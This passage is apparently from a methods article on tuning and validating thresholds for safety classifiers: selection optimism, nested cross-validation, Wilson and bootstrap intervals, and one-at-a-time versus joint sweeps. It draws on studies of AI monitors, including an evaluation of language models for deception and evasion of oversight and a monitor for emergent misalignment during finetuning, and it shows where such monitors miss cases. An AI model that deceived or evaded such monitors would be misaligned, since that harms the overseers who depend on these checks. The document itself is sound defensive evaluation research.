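In the fourth row, tuning the threshold on ten labels closed three-quarters of the F1 gap between the default threshold of 0.5 and the cross-validated threshold, and ten more labels added less than half a point.

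Much of the improvement came from a few benchmarks on which Jev ranked items well but rarely gave a probability above 0.5. On one prompt-injection task, Jev ranked a random positive item above a random negative one 95% of the time, but its F1 was 0.095 at the default threshold and 0.928 at a cross-validated one. When the default is that far off, even a rough estimate of a good threshold raises F1 substantially.

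The default threshold was already reasonable on the eight benchmarks whose labels came from a known correct answer or from a scorer checked against humans. On these benchmarks, fitting the threshold on ten labels lowered F1 by a median of 2.5 points, while cross-validation raised it by 0.8 points (confidence interval −4.3 to 4.4).

The cross-validated threshold failed on 10 of the 31 benchmarks. On four of them, it did no better than flagging every item, which gave an F1 between 0.82 and 0.97 because these benchmarks had only 7 to 27 negatives. On the other six, it scored 1.3 to 15.6 points below the default threshold. These six had 18 to 102 positives among 69 to 300 items, so a shortage of one class doesn't explain the losses. The largest loss was on a privacy benchmark with 18 positives among 98 items, where F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.550.

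The last row of the table matters when reading a reported F1, because a developer who tunes a threshold and reports F1 on the same fold is reporting the oracle figure. Guo and colleagues also averaged results over 48 sets of items, and the generic question scored 0.811 with the oracle threshold and 0.761 with a cross-validated one. Part of this five-point difference arises because each cross-validated threshold used only half the items.

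### Why studies of tuning disagree

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) argue in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that tuning on the test set does much less harm than textbooks suggest. They trained 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks. In each run, they drew a new split of the data, trained 30 randomly configured versions of one model, and selected the version with the highest validation accuracy and the version with the highest test accuracy. The difference in test accuracy between these two selections is what a researcher gains by tuning on the test set.

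On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with 60,000 examples, the average gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points, depending on the model. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition test with 4,076 examples, it was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The gain was zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration, and in 13% of the MRPC runs. The ranking of the eight models did not change on CIFAR-10, and on MRPC only two adjacent models swapped places.

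That result is reassuring for a leaderboard where every entrant tunes the same way, since all of them receive a similar bonus. But an operator deciding whether one detector is good enough needs its actual score, and the bonus makes the reported score too high. Fregonara and colleagues also point out that the average bonus was usually smaller than the variation between runs. The bonus is therefore hard to notice in one run, but it remains when the variation averages out over many runs, because it is never negative.

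Schneider and colleagues found more serious failures in a reanalysis of seven published collections of tuning experiments. They use the term overtuning for cases where a search's final choice has worse true performance than a configuration that was leading earlier. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved true performance at any stage. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, but in 10% the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. Overtuning was almost absent from one collection but occurred in more than half of the runs in two others.

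One collection of searches covered ten datasets under systematically varied conditions, with 500 random configurations in each search. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the gap between the winning configuration's validation score and its true score. For a simple linear classifier with 500 labelled items, 100 of them held back for validation, the estimated gap was 3.0 points of accuracy. With 5,000 items it was 0.5 points. With 500 items and five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, it was 0.2 points. Measuring AUROC instead of accuracy added 2.1 points to the gap, as did using CatBoost, a more flexible learning algorithm.

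| Study | What the researchers chose | Labelled data | Inflation of the winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeflang and colleagues | A cutoff | 40 people | About 6 points of sensitivity and of specificity |
| Leeflang and colleagues | A cutoff | 200 people | About 2 points of each |
| Guo and colleagues | One of 15 to 40 question strategies | Halves of benchmarks with about 30 to 300 items | 3.9 points of F1 (median) |
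| Schneider and colleagues | One of 500 training configurations | 100 validation items | 3.0 points of accuracy |
| Fregonara and colleagues | One of 30 training configurations | Splits of 4,076 items | 1.0 to 1.6 points of accuracy |
| Fregonara and colleagues | One of 30 training configurations | Splits of 60,000 items | 0.1 to 0.2 points of accuracy |

Sample size accounts for much of the disagreement. An accuracy of 94% measured on 10,000 items has a standard error of 0.24 points. Putting that number into the earlier calculation with 30 equally good settings and a correlation of 0.9 gives an excess of about 0.15 points, in line with the CIFAR-10 result. The same calculation gave about 4 points for F1 on 60 transcripts. (Real settings are not equally good, so the match is only rough.)

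The metric also matters. Accuracy counts every item, while F1 depends mostly on the positives and false alarms, which may be a small part of the fold. In the experiments with Jev, selection inflated F1 almost three times as much as AUROC on the same benchmarks. Neither Fregonara and colleagues nor Schneider and colleagues measured F1.

Schneider and colleagues report that longer searches made overtuning more likely at first, but the effect levelled off. Fregonara and colleagues repeated one experiment with 100 configurations instead of 30 and with larger validation and test sets, and the two selection methods still agreed in about half of the runs. They warn that they tested only random search. A developer who looks at each result before deciding what to try next might overfit more.

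A safety classifier tuned for F1 on a few dozen unsafe examples resembles the cases in the upper rows of the table more than it resembles CIFAR-10. It is sensible to expect several points of inflation unless the developer has measured it.

### Keeping the choice out of the score

Cross-validation removes selection optimism only if the developer repeats the choice of settings inside it, which is easy to get wrong when a threshold is applied to stored scores. Suppose a developer divides the 60 transcripts into five groups, counts the outcomes for each of the 190 settings in every group, adds up the counts, and keeps the setting with the best total. Since no training takes place, the totals are the same as if the developer had never divided the fold. The chosen setting scores 0.875 again, with the same inflation.

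The developer has to choose t and k on four groups and score that choice on the fifth. If the scoring model also needs training, the developer needs a second loop inside the first, a procedure called nested cross-validation.

1. Set aside one group of 12 transcripts and leave it out of every decision.
2. Train the scoring model on three of the other four groups and use it to score the fourth. Rotate until all 48 transcripts have scores from a model that did not train on them.
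3. Choose the t and k that maximize F1 on those 48 scores.
4. Train the model again on all 48 transcripts, then apply it with the chosen t and k to the 12 set aside.
5. Repeat the whole process for each of the other four groups.

This takes 25 training runs, five for each group set aside, and produces 60 decisions, each made with a model and a setting that did not use the transcript being judged. The developer should add up the true positives, misses and false alarms over all five groups and calculate F1 once, because an average of five separate F1 scores is erratic. With only three unsafe transcripts in a group, a single miss lowers that group's F1 from 1.0 to 0.8.

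The final figure describes the result of tuning on 48 transcripts, but the developer will normally deploy a detector tuned on all 60, which is probably a little better than the figure suggests. The five choices of t and k, one pair from each round, are also worth reporting. If t is 0.45 in one round and 0.80 in another, the fold is too small to locate the best threshold, even if the F1 is high.

Nested cross-validation cannot supply information that the 60 transcripts lack. The five rounds share most of their data, so their results are not independent. Schneider and colleagues cite Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), who showed that the variance of a cross-validated score has no unbiased estimate. They also cite experiments by Lévesque (2018) in which setting aside a separate selection set made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning.

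Schneider and colleagues recommend repeated cross-validation for small datasets. Its main drawback is the extra computation, which hardly matters when only t and k are being tuned on stored scores, so a developer could split the transcripts in 100 different ways and choose t and k afresh each time. This protects against selection optimism only if the developer doesn't use the results to make another choice. If they run nested cross-validation on ten detectors and report the best score, that score is again biased upward by selection.

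### Intervals for recall and F1

Even with fixed settings and untouched test items, a small sample gives an imprecise result. If the 14 of 15 unsafe transcripts caught had come from such a test, recall would be 0.933, and the standard 95% confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, would run from 0.81 to 1.06, even though recall cannot exceed 1. Anglin found in simulations that Wald intervals can contain the true value in as few as 60% of samples when the sample is small and performance is high.

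The Wilson interval does much better. For x successes in n trials it is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It pulls the estimate toward one half, roughly as if the sample had contained two more successes and two more failures. For 14 out of 15 it gives a recall between 0.70 and 0.99. For 3 false alarms among 45 safe transcripts it gives a false-alarm rate between 2.3% and 17.9%. A detector that misses 30% of unsafe transcripts and one that misses 1% are both compatible with this result.

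An interval for F1 can be derived from J = TP/(TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among all items except true negatives, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J). The Wilson formula applies to J but not directly to F1, which is not a proportion. With 14 true positives among 18 transcripts, excluding true negatives, the Wilson interval for J runs from 0.548 to 0.910, which gives an interval for F1 of 0.71 to 0.95. This assumes that the items are independent and the settings were fixed beforehand.

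Researchers more often use the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing from the existing one. With 60 transcripts, they draw 60 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate F1 on that sample and repeat the process a thousand times or more. The percentile interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

On small samples this interval tends to be too narrow and too high, because resampling can only reuse the errors in the sample. The one missed transcript in the fold is absent from about 36% of the resamples, which therefore have perfect recall. If the fold had contained no errors, every resample would score 1.0 and the interval would have zero width.

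Anglin's remedy adds one imaginary item to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling. The fold then has 15 true positives, 2 misses, 4 false alarms and 43 true negatives, and each resample draws 64 items instead of 60. These counts lower the F1 from 0.875 to 0.833, which shifts the interval downward. A resample can also contain errors that the real sample lacked. In a large sample, the four extra items have little effect.

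Anglin tested the plain percentile interval and the version with imaginary items on simulated classifiers with precision and recall between 0.50 and 0.95. The samples had 30 to 500 items, of which 10% were positive on average. For each combination, Anglin simulated 1,000 samples and measured coverage, or how often a 95% interval contained the true F1. The plain interval's coverage rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 items and was often below 95% with 100 to 300. Coverage for the version with imaginary items was almost always 95%.

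Those simulations treat items as independent, but transcripts from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 60 transcripts come from 12 tasks, five from each, and differences between tasks account for a tenth of the variation in correctness. The variance is then 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 1.4 times what it would be for independent items, according to a standard formula that Anglin uses. The fold therefore gives only about as much information as 43 independent transcripts.

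The bootstrap can account for the grouping of transcripts by task by first drawing tasks at random and then drawing transcripts within each chosen task. In one of Anglin's simulations, with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, intervals from this two-stage method contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% when the method drew people but kept all of their texts. Both versions included imaginary items.

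Narrow intervals require many positives. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of about 0.90 to within 5 points either way at 95% confidence requires about 138 positive items. If a quarter of transcripts are unsafe, that means labelling about 552. A margin of 10 points requires 36 positives, or about 144 transcripts.

These methods all assume that the settings were fixed before the researcher saw the items. An interval calculated from the tuned fold is centred on an inflated score, and a better formula doesn't correct that. One solution is to repeat the tuning within every resample, as Guo and colleagues do when they calculate intervals for their strategies. Each resample then involves choosing a strategy and testing it on held-out items. All copies of a duplicated transcript need to stay on the same side of the split, or the detector will be tuned and tested on the same item.

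### Comparing two settings on the same items

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two settings of one detector, because both scores rise when a resample happens to contain many easy transcripts. On the invented fold, the tuned setting scores 0.875 and a setting with one more false alarm scores 0.848. Each score has a standard error of more than 6 points, which makes the difference of less than 3 points look meaningless, but most of that uncertainty is common to both settings.

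Paired resampling removes the sampling error that the two settings share. In each resample, the researcher calculates both F1 scores on the same transcripts and records the difference. Here the settings disagree on only one transcript. The two scores are equal in the roughly 36% of resamples that omit it, and the tuned setting scores higher in the rest. The standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, compared with about 9 if each setting had been tested on its own sample of 60 transcripts. The paired interval still reaches zero, which is appropriate because the evidence for a difference comes from a single transcript.

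Pairing helps less when the two settings disagree on more transcripts. The more cautious setting, which catches 12 unsafe transcripts and raises no false alarms, scores 0.889, 1.4 points above the tuned setting. If it misses the transcript that the tuned setting misses, plus two others, the settings disagree on five transcripts. The paired standard error is then about 7.5 points, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −13 to +16 points. The fold can't show which setting has the higher F1, so the relative harm of misses and false alarms is a better basis for choosing.

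Guo and colleagues used paired resampling to test whether extra context improved Jev's judgments. In a benchmark of deceptive answers, they showed Jev the instruction that had given the answering model its deceptive goal. AUROC rose by 5.0 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 7.7. The items and labels were the same with and without the instruction, so differences in item difficulty could not explain the gain.

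A paired comparison is fair only if neither setting was chosen for its score on the items being compared. When a developer picks the best of 190 settings on a fold and then compares it with the default of 0.5 on the same fold, the chosen setting has an advantage because it was selected partly for chance success on those items. A fair comparison requires new transcripts or a procedure that repeats the tuning.

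## Sweeps that change one setting at a time

Resampling shows how much a tuned F1 score depends on which items are in the fold. A developer can test how much the score depends on the settings by keeping the items fixed and changing one setting at a time, with the others at their tuned values. This sweep is quick to run and easy to read, but it leaves most combinations of settings untested.

### Running the sweep

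1. Take the tuned setting as the baseline.
2. Choose a range for each setting and write down the reason for it.
3. Move one setting through its range and hold all the others at their tuned values.
4. At each value, record the misses, false alarms, recall, precision and F1.
5. Return that setting to its tuned value and repeat with the next one.

Suppose that the invented ten-step detector has a tuned minimum count of k = 3 and that, at the tuned t, each step reaches the threshold with probability 0.5 in an unsafe transcript and 0.10 in a safe one, independently of the other steps (a simplification). For 15 unsafe and 45 safe transcripts, a sweep of k would then give these results on average:

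| k | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 0.999 | 0.338 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 11.9 | 0.989 | 0.555 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.945 | 0.818 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.828 | 0.956 | 0.887 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.992 | 0.765 |

F1 falls sharply when k drops below 3 or rises above 4. Lowering k from 3 to 2 lowers F1 by 17 points, because false alarms rise from about 3 to 12. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers F1 by 12 points, because misses more than double. Raising k from 3 to 4 changes F1 by only one point, but misses triple and false alarms fall by four-fifths.

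The number of evaluations in a one-at-a-time sweep grows slowly with the number of settings. With 19 values of t and 10 of k, the sweep needs 28 evaluations, compared with 190 for every combination. With six settings of five values each, it needs 25, compared with 15,625. The difference hardly matters for t and k, because the developer can apply them to stored scores, but it can determine which sweeps are feasible when each new value means running a language model again.

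The results of a sweep also depend on which items it uses. On the fold used for tuning, the tuned combination already has the highest F1 in the search, so moving to another combination in the search can only lower F1 or leave it level, and part of any fall is selection optimism. On a separate test set, F1 can also rise. The table gives expected results rather than those from one fold, and in it k = 4 does slightly better than the tuned value.

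### How far to move a setting

Almost any detector looks insensitive if the sweep covers a narrow enough range, so a claim of robustness means little without the range and the reason for choosing it. One convenient rule is to change every setting by the same percentage, such as ±20%. This is reasonable for a quantity like a time limit, where zero means no time at all. For a threshold, however, the effect of a 20% change depends on how the developer happened to scale the scores.

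Testing a threshold 20% above and below its best value can make the same detector look robust or fragile, depending on the score scale. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the best threshold was 1.28, with a peak F1 of 0.74 at a 25% base rate. Moving the threshold by 20% in either direction, to 1.02 or 1.54, leaves F1 at 0.73. If the developer adds 10 to every score, a threshold of 11.28 produces exactly the same decisions as before. But a 20% change is now 2.26, which reduces F1 to 0.44 when the threshold moves down and to 0.12 when it moves up.

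The same difficulty arises with probabilities, even though they have a natural zero. Raising a threshold of 0.975 by 20% gives 1.17, which is above the maximum probability of 1, and lowering it by 20% gives 0.78. The developer could equally apply the 20% change to the remaining probability, 0.025, which gives a threshold range of 0.970 to 0.980, or to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives 0.949 to 0.988.

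Some scores can also be negative. *Detecting Malicious Concepts Without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to screen files that teach an image generator to draw a new subject. It defines a measure, based on cosine similarity, of how closely the numbers in a file resemble known harmful examples. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a 20% rule would move a threshold of 0.05 by only 0.01 and would not move a threshold of 0 at all. The rule also doesn't suit whole-number settings, since 20% of k = 3 is 0.6.

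A better range covers the values the setting could plausibly have had. If tuning on resampled folds produced thresholds from 0.45 to 0.80, the developer could easily have deployed any of them, so the sweep should cover at least that range. Developers can also define the range by the thresholds' effect, for example from the threshold that flags half as many items as the tuned one to the threshold that flags twice as many. A range defined this way doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled. If operators can adjust a setting, the sweep should include every value they can choose.

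### A flat curve and a steep one

Automated repair tools sometimes produce a software patch that passes all the tests but is still wrong. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong et al., 2023) presents a detector for such patches. It first compares the behaviour of the patched program with that of the faulty original and of a correct repair, and flags the patch if it breaks either of two rules. If the patch breaks neither, a trained classifier scores it, and the detector compares the score with a threshold.

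The researchers varied this threshold across its whole range on 139 test patches. F1 stayed above 0.8 from 0.1 to 0.9, and they concluded that the threshold had a limited effect on F1 and accuracy, although precision and recall changed. But 109 of the 139 patches were wrong, so flagging every patch would give an F1 of 218/248, or 0.88. Staying above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that the detector works well across the range. The rest of the curve is more informative, with F1 rising from 0.89 at a threshold of 0 to about 0.95 near 0.6, then falling back to 0.89 at 0.9.

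The detector's default threshold, 0.975, lies outside the headline result's range of 0.1 to 0.9. Le-Cong and colleagues chose it on separate validation patches, aiming not to reject correct ones. On the test patches, it wrongly flagged 3 of the 30 correct patches and missed 23 of the 109 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.87. Flagging every patch would score marginally higher, but a user who wants to keep correct patches would much prefer the default. F1 drops below 0.7 at a threshold of 1.0, so the steepest fall is just above the default and outside the headline range.

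F1 would have fallen further without the two rules, which do not use the threshold. On their own, the rules caught 56 of the 109 wrong patches and reached an F1 of 0.67, which Le-Cong and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the detector's performance. Two rival detectors did well only at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 and lost much of their F1 as the threshold rose to 0.9. Part of that difference may come from how the detectors' scores are spread. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 changes many more decisions for a detector whose scores are mostly below 0.5 than for one whose scores are nearly all close to 1.

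By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) found that F1 was highly sensitive to the cut-off used with TracIn, a method for finding wrongly labelled images in training data. TracIn ranks the images by how strongly each one affects the model's error on that same image during training, since wrong labels tend to have a large effect. The user then chooses how many images to flag from the top of the list, and F1 dropped substantially when this number was too high or too low.

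High sensitivity does not mean that the ranking is poor. Suppose that P images have wrong labels and that a perfect ranking puts all of them at the top. If the user flags n images, then

F1 = 2 × min(n, P) / (n + P).

With a perfect ranking, flagging exactly P images, where P is the number of wrong labels, gives an F1 of 1.0. Flagging half or twice as many gives 0.67. Misjudging the number of wrong labels by a factor of two therefore lowers F1 by a third, even when the ranking has no errors.

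For their main comparison, Srikanth and colleagues took TracIn's cut-off from another method, confident learning, which estimates how many labels are wrong. This cut-off was very close to the best one, and they warn that the extra information may have raised TracIn's scores. A user without a good estimate of the number of errors will probably get a lower F1 than the published one.

Different base rates explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Flagging every item as positive would give an F1 of 0.88 for the patches but 0.18 in one of the mislabelling experiments, which altered 10% of the labels. A threshold that was too low could therefore lower F1 much less for the patches.

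### Stable rankings, unstable rates

An evaluation can keep the same ranking across thresholds while the underlying numbers change by a large factor. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 1,052 fictional scenarios that create opportunities for deception, evasion of oversight and similar behaviour. A judge model compares each response with a checklist of warning signs. The score is the weighted share of signs that the judge finds, and a scenario counts as a detection if the score is above 0.3.

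The sweep covered nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. It measured the share of scenarios above the threshold, called the detection rate, and not F1, which would have required independent labels for the responses. Results for three of the models were as follows:

| Model | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 48.2% | 14.45% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.72% | 49.7% |
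| glm-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.53% | 51.3% |

Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.95 between the model rankings at every pair of thresholds. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that comparisons between models are robust to the choice of threshold. This is convincing for the broad order, since glm-5 had the lowest rate at every threshold. But the order can still change when the correlation is this high. With 11 models, five pairs of neighbours could swap places and the correlation would still be 0.955. The researchers also write that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate at every threshold, but their figures put glm-4.7 above it at 0.1 and 0.5.

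The gap between models depends heavily on the threshold. The detection rate for glm-4.7 was about twice that of glm-5 at a threshold of 0.1, five times at 0.3 and 18 times at 0.5. A company that refused to deploy any model with a rate above 10% would reject glm-5 at the default threshold and accept it at 0.5. Kumarage and colleagues found no natural break in the scores at which to set the threshold. They call the choice partly a judgement about acceptable risk and recommend looking at several thresholds before a high-stakes decision.

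A setting can appear irrelevant because it excludes nothing, as a second cut-off in the same evaluation shows. The researchers measured how many scenarios had at least one warning sign, and how many had at least one serious sign, meaning a weight of 0.7 or more. The instructions for writing the checklists provide only for weights between 0.7 and 1.0, so every sign that follows them is serious and the two rates have to agree. The rates were identical for every model, which the researchers took to mean that the scenarios provoke substantive risks. Lowering this cut-off would have no effect, but raising it to 0.8 might have a large one.

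### When the threshold also defines the positives

Sweeps are harder to interpret when one number both triggers the alarm and determines which cases count as positive. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies models that begin to give harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Its monitor uses a model's internal activations at regular checkpoints during training to predict the share of the model's answers that are misaligned. Another language model measures that share by grading the model's answers.

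A checkpoint counts as dangerous if the measured share is above 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted share is above 6%. In the main test, 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of them and raised 5 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.979. Raising both thresholds to 8% would change which checkpoints count as dangerous as well as which ones trigger alarms. F1 might then rise because the monitor had become better at finding the original dangerous checkpoints, or because the borderline ones no longer counted.

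In a second experiment, the detector missed six checkpoints from models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, a miss rate of 6.2%. At these six, between 6.06% and 8.33% of answers were measured as misaligned. Raising only the cutoff for "dangerous", from 6% to 8.4%, would therefore eliminate every miss without changing which checkpoints the detector flags. Any flagged checkpoint between 6% and 8.4% would become a false alarm.

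Using separate numbers for the definition of danger and the alarm threshold solves this problem. Varying the alarm threshold while the definition stays at 6% tests a detection setting. Varying the definition instead, with the alarm threshold fixed, tests how much the result depends on what the evaluator counts as dangerous. Both tests are useful, but only the first supports a claim that the detector is robust to its settings.

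Nghiem and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts used to build the monitor. After another model paraphrased all 70 prompts, the monitor ranked checkpoints almost as well as before, with AUROC falling from 0.989 to 0.984. But at the fixed 6% threshold, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, or from 4 checkpoints to 19. False alarms stayed at 5, so F1 fell to 0.943. Lowering the threshold to 5.1% reduced the miss rate to 4.6%. The best threshold therefore depends on the prompts, which a threshold sweep with the original prompts could not have shown.

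### The untested corners

The number of settings limits how much a one-at-a-time sweep can cover. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni explained this geometrically in their 2010 paper *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If every setting is scaled so that its range has the same length, the possible combinations fill a square for two settings, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. A sweep from a baseline at the centre moves straight towards the middle of each face, so it never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube.

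In n dimensions, the ball's share of the cube's volume is

π^(n/2) / (2^n × Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two settings, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. The rest of the volume lies towards the corners, where several settings are far from their tuned values at once. With ten settings, a corner is 3.2 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

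Even these percentages overstate the sweep's coverage, because it tests only points along the axes and not the whole ball. But volume measures only how much the sweep leaves untested, and F1 may still be good in the untested region. If the settings' effects on F1 add up, a sweep along the axes is enough to predict F1 at any corner.

A 2019 review by Saltelli and colleagues, *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, found that 42% of the highly cited papers it examined failed the elementary requirement of properly exploring the space of inputs. The review covered mathematical models in many disciplines, so the figure is not an estimate for safety classifiers, but it does show that one-at-a-time sweeps shouldn't be trusted just because they are widely used.

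### Are interactions weak enough to ignore?

A one-at-a-time sweep can miss a large fall in F1 even when only two settings matter. A developer might answer that a typical detector has only two or three settings that matter, and that their effects are nearly separate. The first point has some merit, because if eight of ten settings have no effect anywhere in the cube, the problem has two dimensions and the figure of 0.25% is irrelevant.

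In the ten-step detector, suppose that raising t lowers the chance that a step reaches the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 in unsafe transcripts and from 0.10 to 0.05 in safe ones. The base rate is still 25%, and the steps are still independent. F1 for each combination is:

| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned t | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.887 |
| Raised t | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.653 |

Raising t alone lowers F1 by 4.4 points from the baseline of 0.877, and raising k to 4 alone increases it by 1.0 point. If these effects added up, making both changes would give 0.843. The actual F1 is 0.653, 19 points lower. A developer who saw only the two separate results might conclude that both settings were safe to raise.

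Raising t and requiring four flagged steps instead of three both make the detector stricter, and it tolerates either change alone but not both. At the tuned t, an unsafe transcript has five flagged steps on average, so requiring four lowers recall only from 0.945 to 0.828. Raising t reduces the average to 3.5. Most unsafe transcripts still have at least three flagged steps, and recall at k = 3 is 0.738. But slightly more than half have fewer than four, so recall at k = 4 is 0.486. Precision is then above 0.99, but F1 is still low because the detector misses more than half of the unsafe transcripts.

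The interaction between k and t can also help the developer. Lowering k to 2 alone reduces F1 sharply, to 0.711, and raising t alone reduces it slightly. Making both changes gives 0.841, because the stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms that the lower count lets in. A one-at-a-time sweep would make k = 2 look fragile, even though it is the best of the three k values once t is higher.

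One setting can even seem to have no effect because of the value of another. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when at least k steps are flagged within a window of w consecutive steps. If the tuned k is 1, changing w makes no difference, since a single flagged step triggers the alarm. If k rises to 3, w determines whether three flagged steps scattered across a long transcript trigger it. A developer who dropped w from the analysis because of the first result would miss this effect.

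Nor does careful tuning remove the problem. Near a smooth peak, moving two settings by x and y lowers F1 by approximately

ax² + by² + 2cxy.

Changing one setting at a time measures a and b but not the interaction, c. F1 cannot rise in any direction from a peak, so c must lie between −√(ab) and √(ab), but it can be anywhere in that range. If each change alone lowers F1 by 0.2 points, the two together can lower it by anything from 0 to 0.8 points. For n settings with equal individual losses, the largest possible combined loss is n² times the loss from one. Five settings that each lower F1 by 0.2 points alone could therefore lower it by 5 points together, compared with 1 point if their effects added up.

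Developers therefore have to measure whether interactions are weak in each detector. They were not weak in one real case, the monitor whose best threshold shifted with the wording of its prompts. For two settings, this check can require few extra evaluations. The developer can add the combinations in which both settings make the detector stricter and those in which both make it more lenient. On the ten-step detector, one extra evaluation with t and k both raised would have revealed the fall to 0.653.

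## Joint sweeps and the worst F1 across combinations

Measuring F1 with both t and k raised took one extra evaluation and revealed a drop that was not apparent from raising either one alone. In a joint sweep, the developer checks for such drops systematically by listing the values each setting could take and measuring F1 at every combination, or at a random sample of combinations if there are too many.

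### Worst-case F1, the drop and the failing share

Suppose that lowering t in the invented ten-step detector raises the chance that a step reaches the threshold to 0.65 in unsafe transcripts and 0.20 in safe ones. With the other assumptions unchanged, three values of t and three of k give nine expected F1 scores:

| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered t | 0.516 | 0.672 | 0.834 |
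| Tuned t | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.887 |
| Raised t | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.653 |

Worst-case F1 is the lowest F1 over a stated set of combinations. Here it is 0.516, 36 points below the tuned setting. A developer can also report the share of combinations below a performance floor, the lowest performance acceptable for the deployment. With a floor of 0.70, three of the nine combinations fail.

A one-at-a-time sweep covers only the middle row and the middle column, so its lowest F1 would be 0.672, a drop of 20 points. The worst combination is in a corner, where a low threshold and a low count both make the detector more lenient. In the corners where one change makes the detector stricter and the other makes it more lenient, F1 stays above 0.83.

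Which detector looks safer can depend on whether you compare worst-case F1 or the failing share. One detector might score 0.85 at 99 combinations and 0.30 at the last, while another scores 0.69 at 40 combinations and 0.85 at the other 60. With a floor of 0.70, the first detector fails at 1% of combinations and the second at 40%, but the first has a far lower worst-case F1 (0.30, compared with 0.69).

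Recall and the false-alarm rate at the worst combinations are also worth reporting. With t lowered and k = 2, the invented detector catches 99.9% of unsafe transcripts but flags 62% of safe ones. It flags 0.1% of safe transcripts with t raised and k = 4, but misses more than half of the unsafe ones. An operator with plenty of reviewers might prefer the first combination, even though its F1 is lower.

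### What a joint sweep costs

With five settings of five values each, varying one setting at a time takes 21 evaluations, and varying them jointly takes 5⁵, or 3,125. If each evaluation requires an hour of training, the first sweep takes 21 hours on one machine and the second takes 130 days. Settings that apply to stored scores take almost no time to sweep.

Many detectors have settings of both kinds. A developer could train 20 versions of the scoring model, store the scores from each, and apply all 190 combinations of t and k to every version. This tests 3,800 combinations with 20 training runs. But it samples the training settings only 20 times, so the results are not equivalent to 3,800 independent draws.

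When every run in a sweep is expensive, a statistical model can predict the results of untested combinations. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) fits such a model, then chooses the next runs to reduce the model's uncertainty as much as possible. The paper's experiments took 1,138 GPU hours in total and cost roughly $775. The model assumes that results change fairly smoothly with the settings, so it is better for finding broad trends than for finding one isolated bad combination.

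### D²-Monitor under one and two moving settings

Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of sweep on D²-Monitor, in which a larger classifier takes over when more than λ steps fall within the margin τ. They tested two designs for that classifier, a simple neural network and one that uses attention to weigh the steps. Both sweeps used the language model LLaDA-8B-Instruct and measured macro-F1.

| | Sweep of λ alone | Joint sweep of τ and λ |
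|---|---|---|
| Training data | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix |
| Test data | ToxicChat | ToxicChat |
| Values covered | λ from 4 to 27, τ fixed | A grid whose ranges appear only in a chart |
| Variation with the simple network | Under 0.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Variation with attention | Under 0.8 points | 3.3 points |

The joint sweep produced more than four times as much variation. This could be because two settings changed together, or because the monitors in the joint sweep had trained on a different dataset, WildGuardMix, which contains many prompts written to evade safety filters. Sweeping λ alone on those same monitors would separate the two explanations.

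Another experiment suggests that λ interacts only weakly with the rule for selecting which steps the larger classifier reads. Liu and colleagues compared 11 such rules, and the tuned λ ranged from 4 to 29 across the rules and classifier designs. Yet reusing the value tuned for the default rule changed macro-F1 by at most 0.6 points. This was a single run within ToxicChat, so it doesn't rule out stronger interactions when the dataset changes.

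Liu and colleagues conclude from the joint sweep that their cross-dataset results do not depend on a narrow choice of settings. That is reasonable for overall performance, but less so for the monitor's lead over the baselines. After training on WildGuardMix, the simple-network version scored 73.2 on ToxicChat and the attention version 75.3, compared with 72.2 for the strongest baseline. These leads of 1.0 and 3.1 points are smaller than the variation across the grid, so some combinations may score below the baseline. Within ToxicChat, the leads were 2.5 and 2.7 points and the variation was under 0.8, so the monitor would stay ahead at any λ in the tested range. A full comparison would also vary the baselines' settings.

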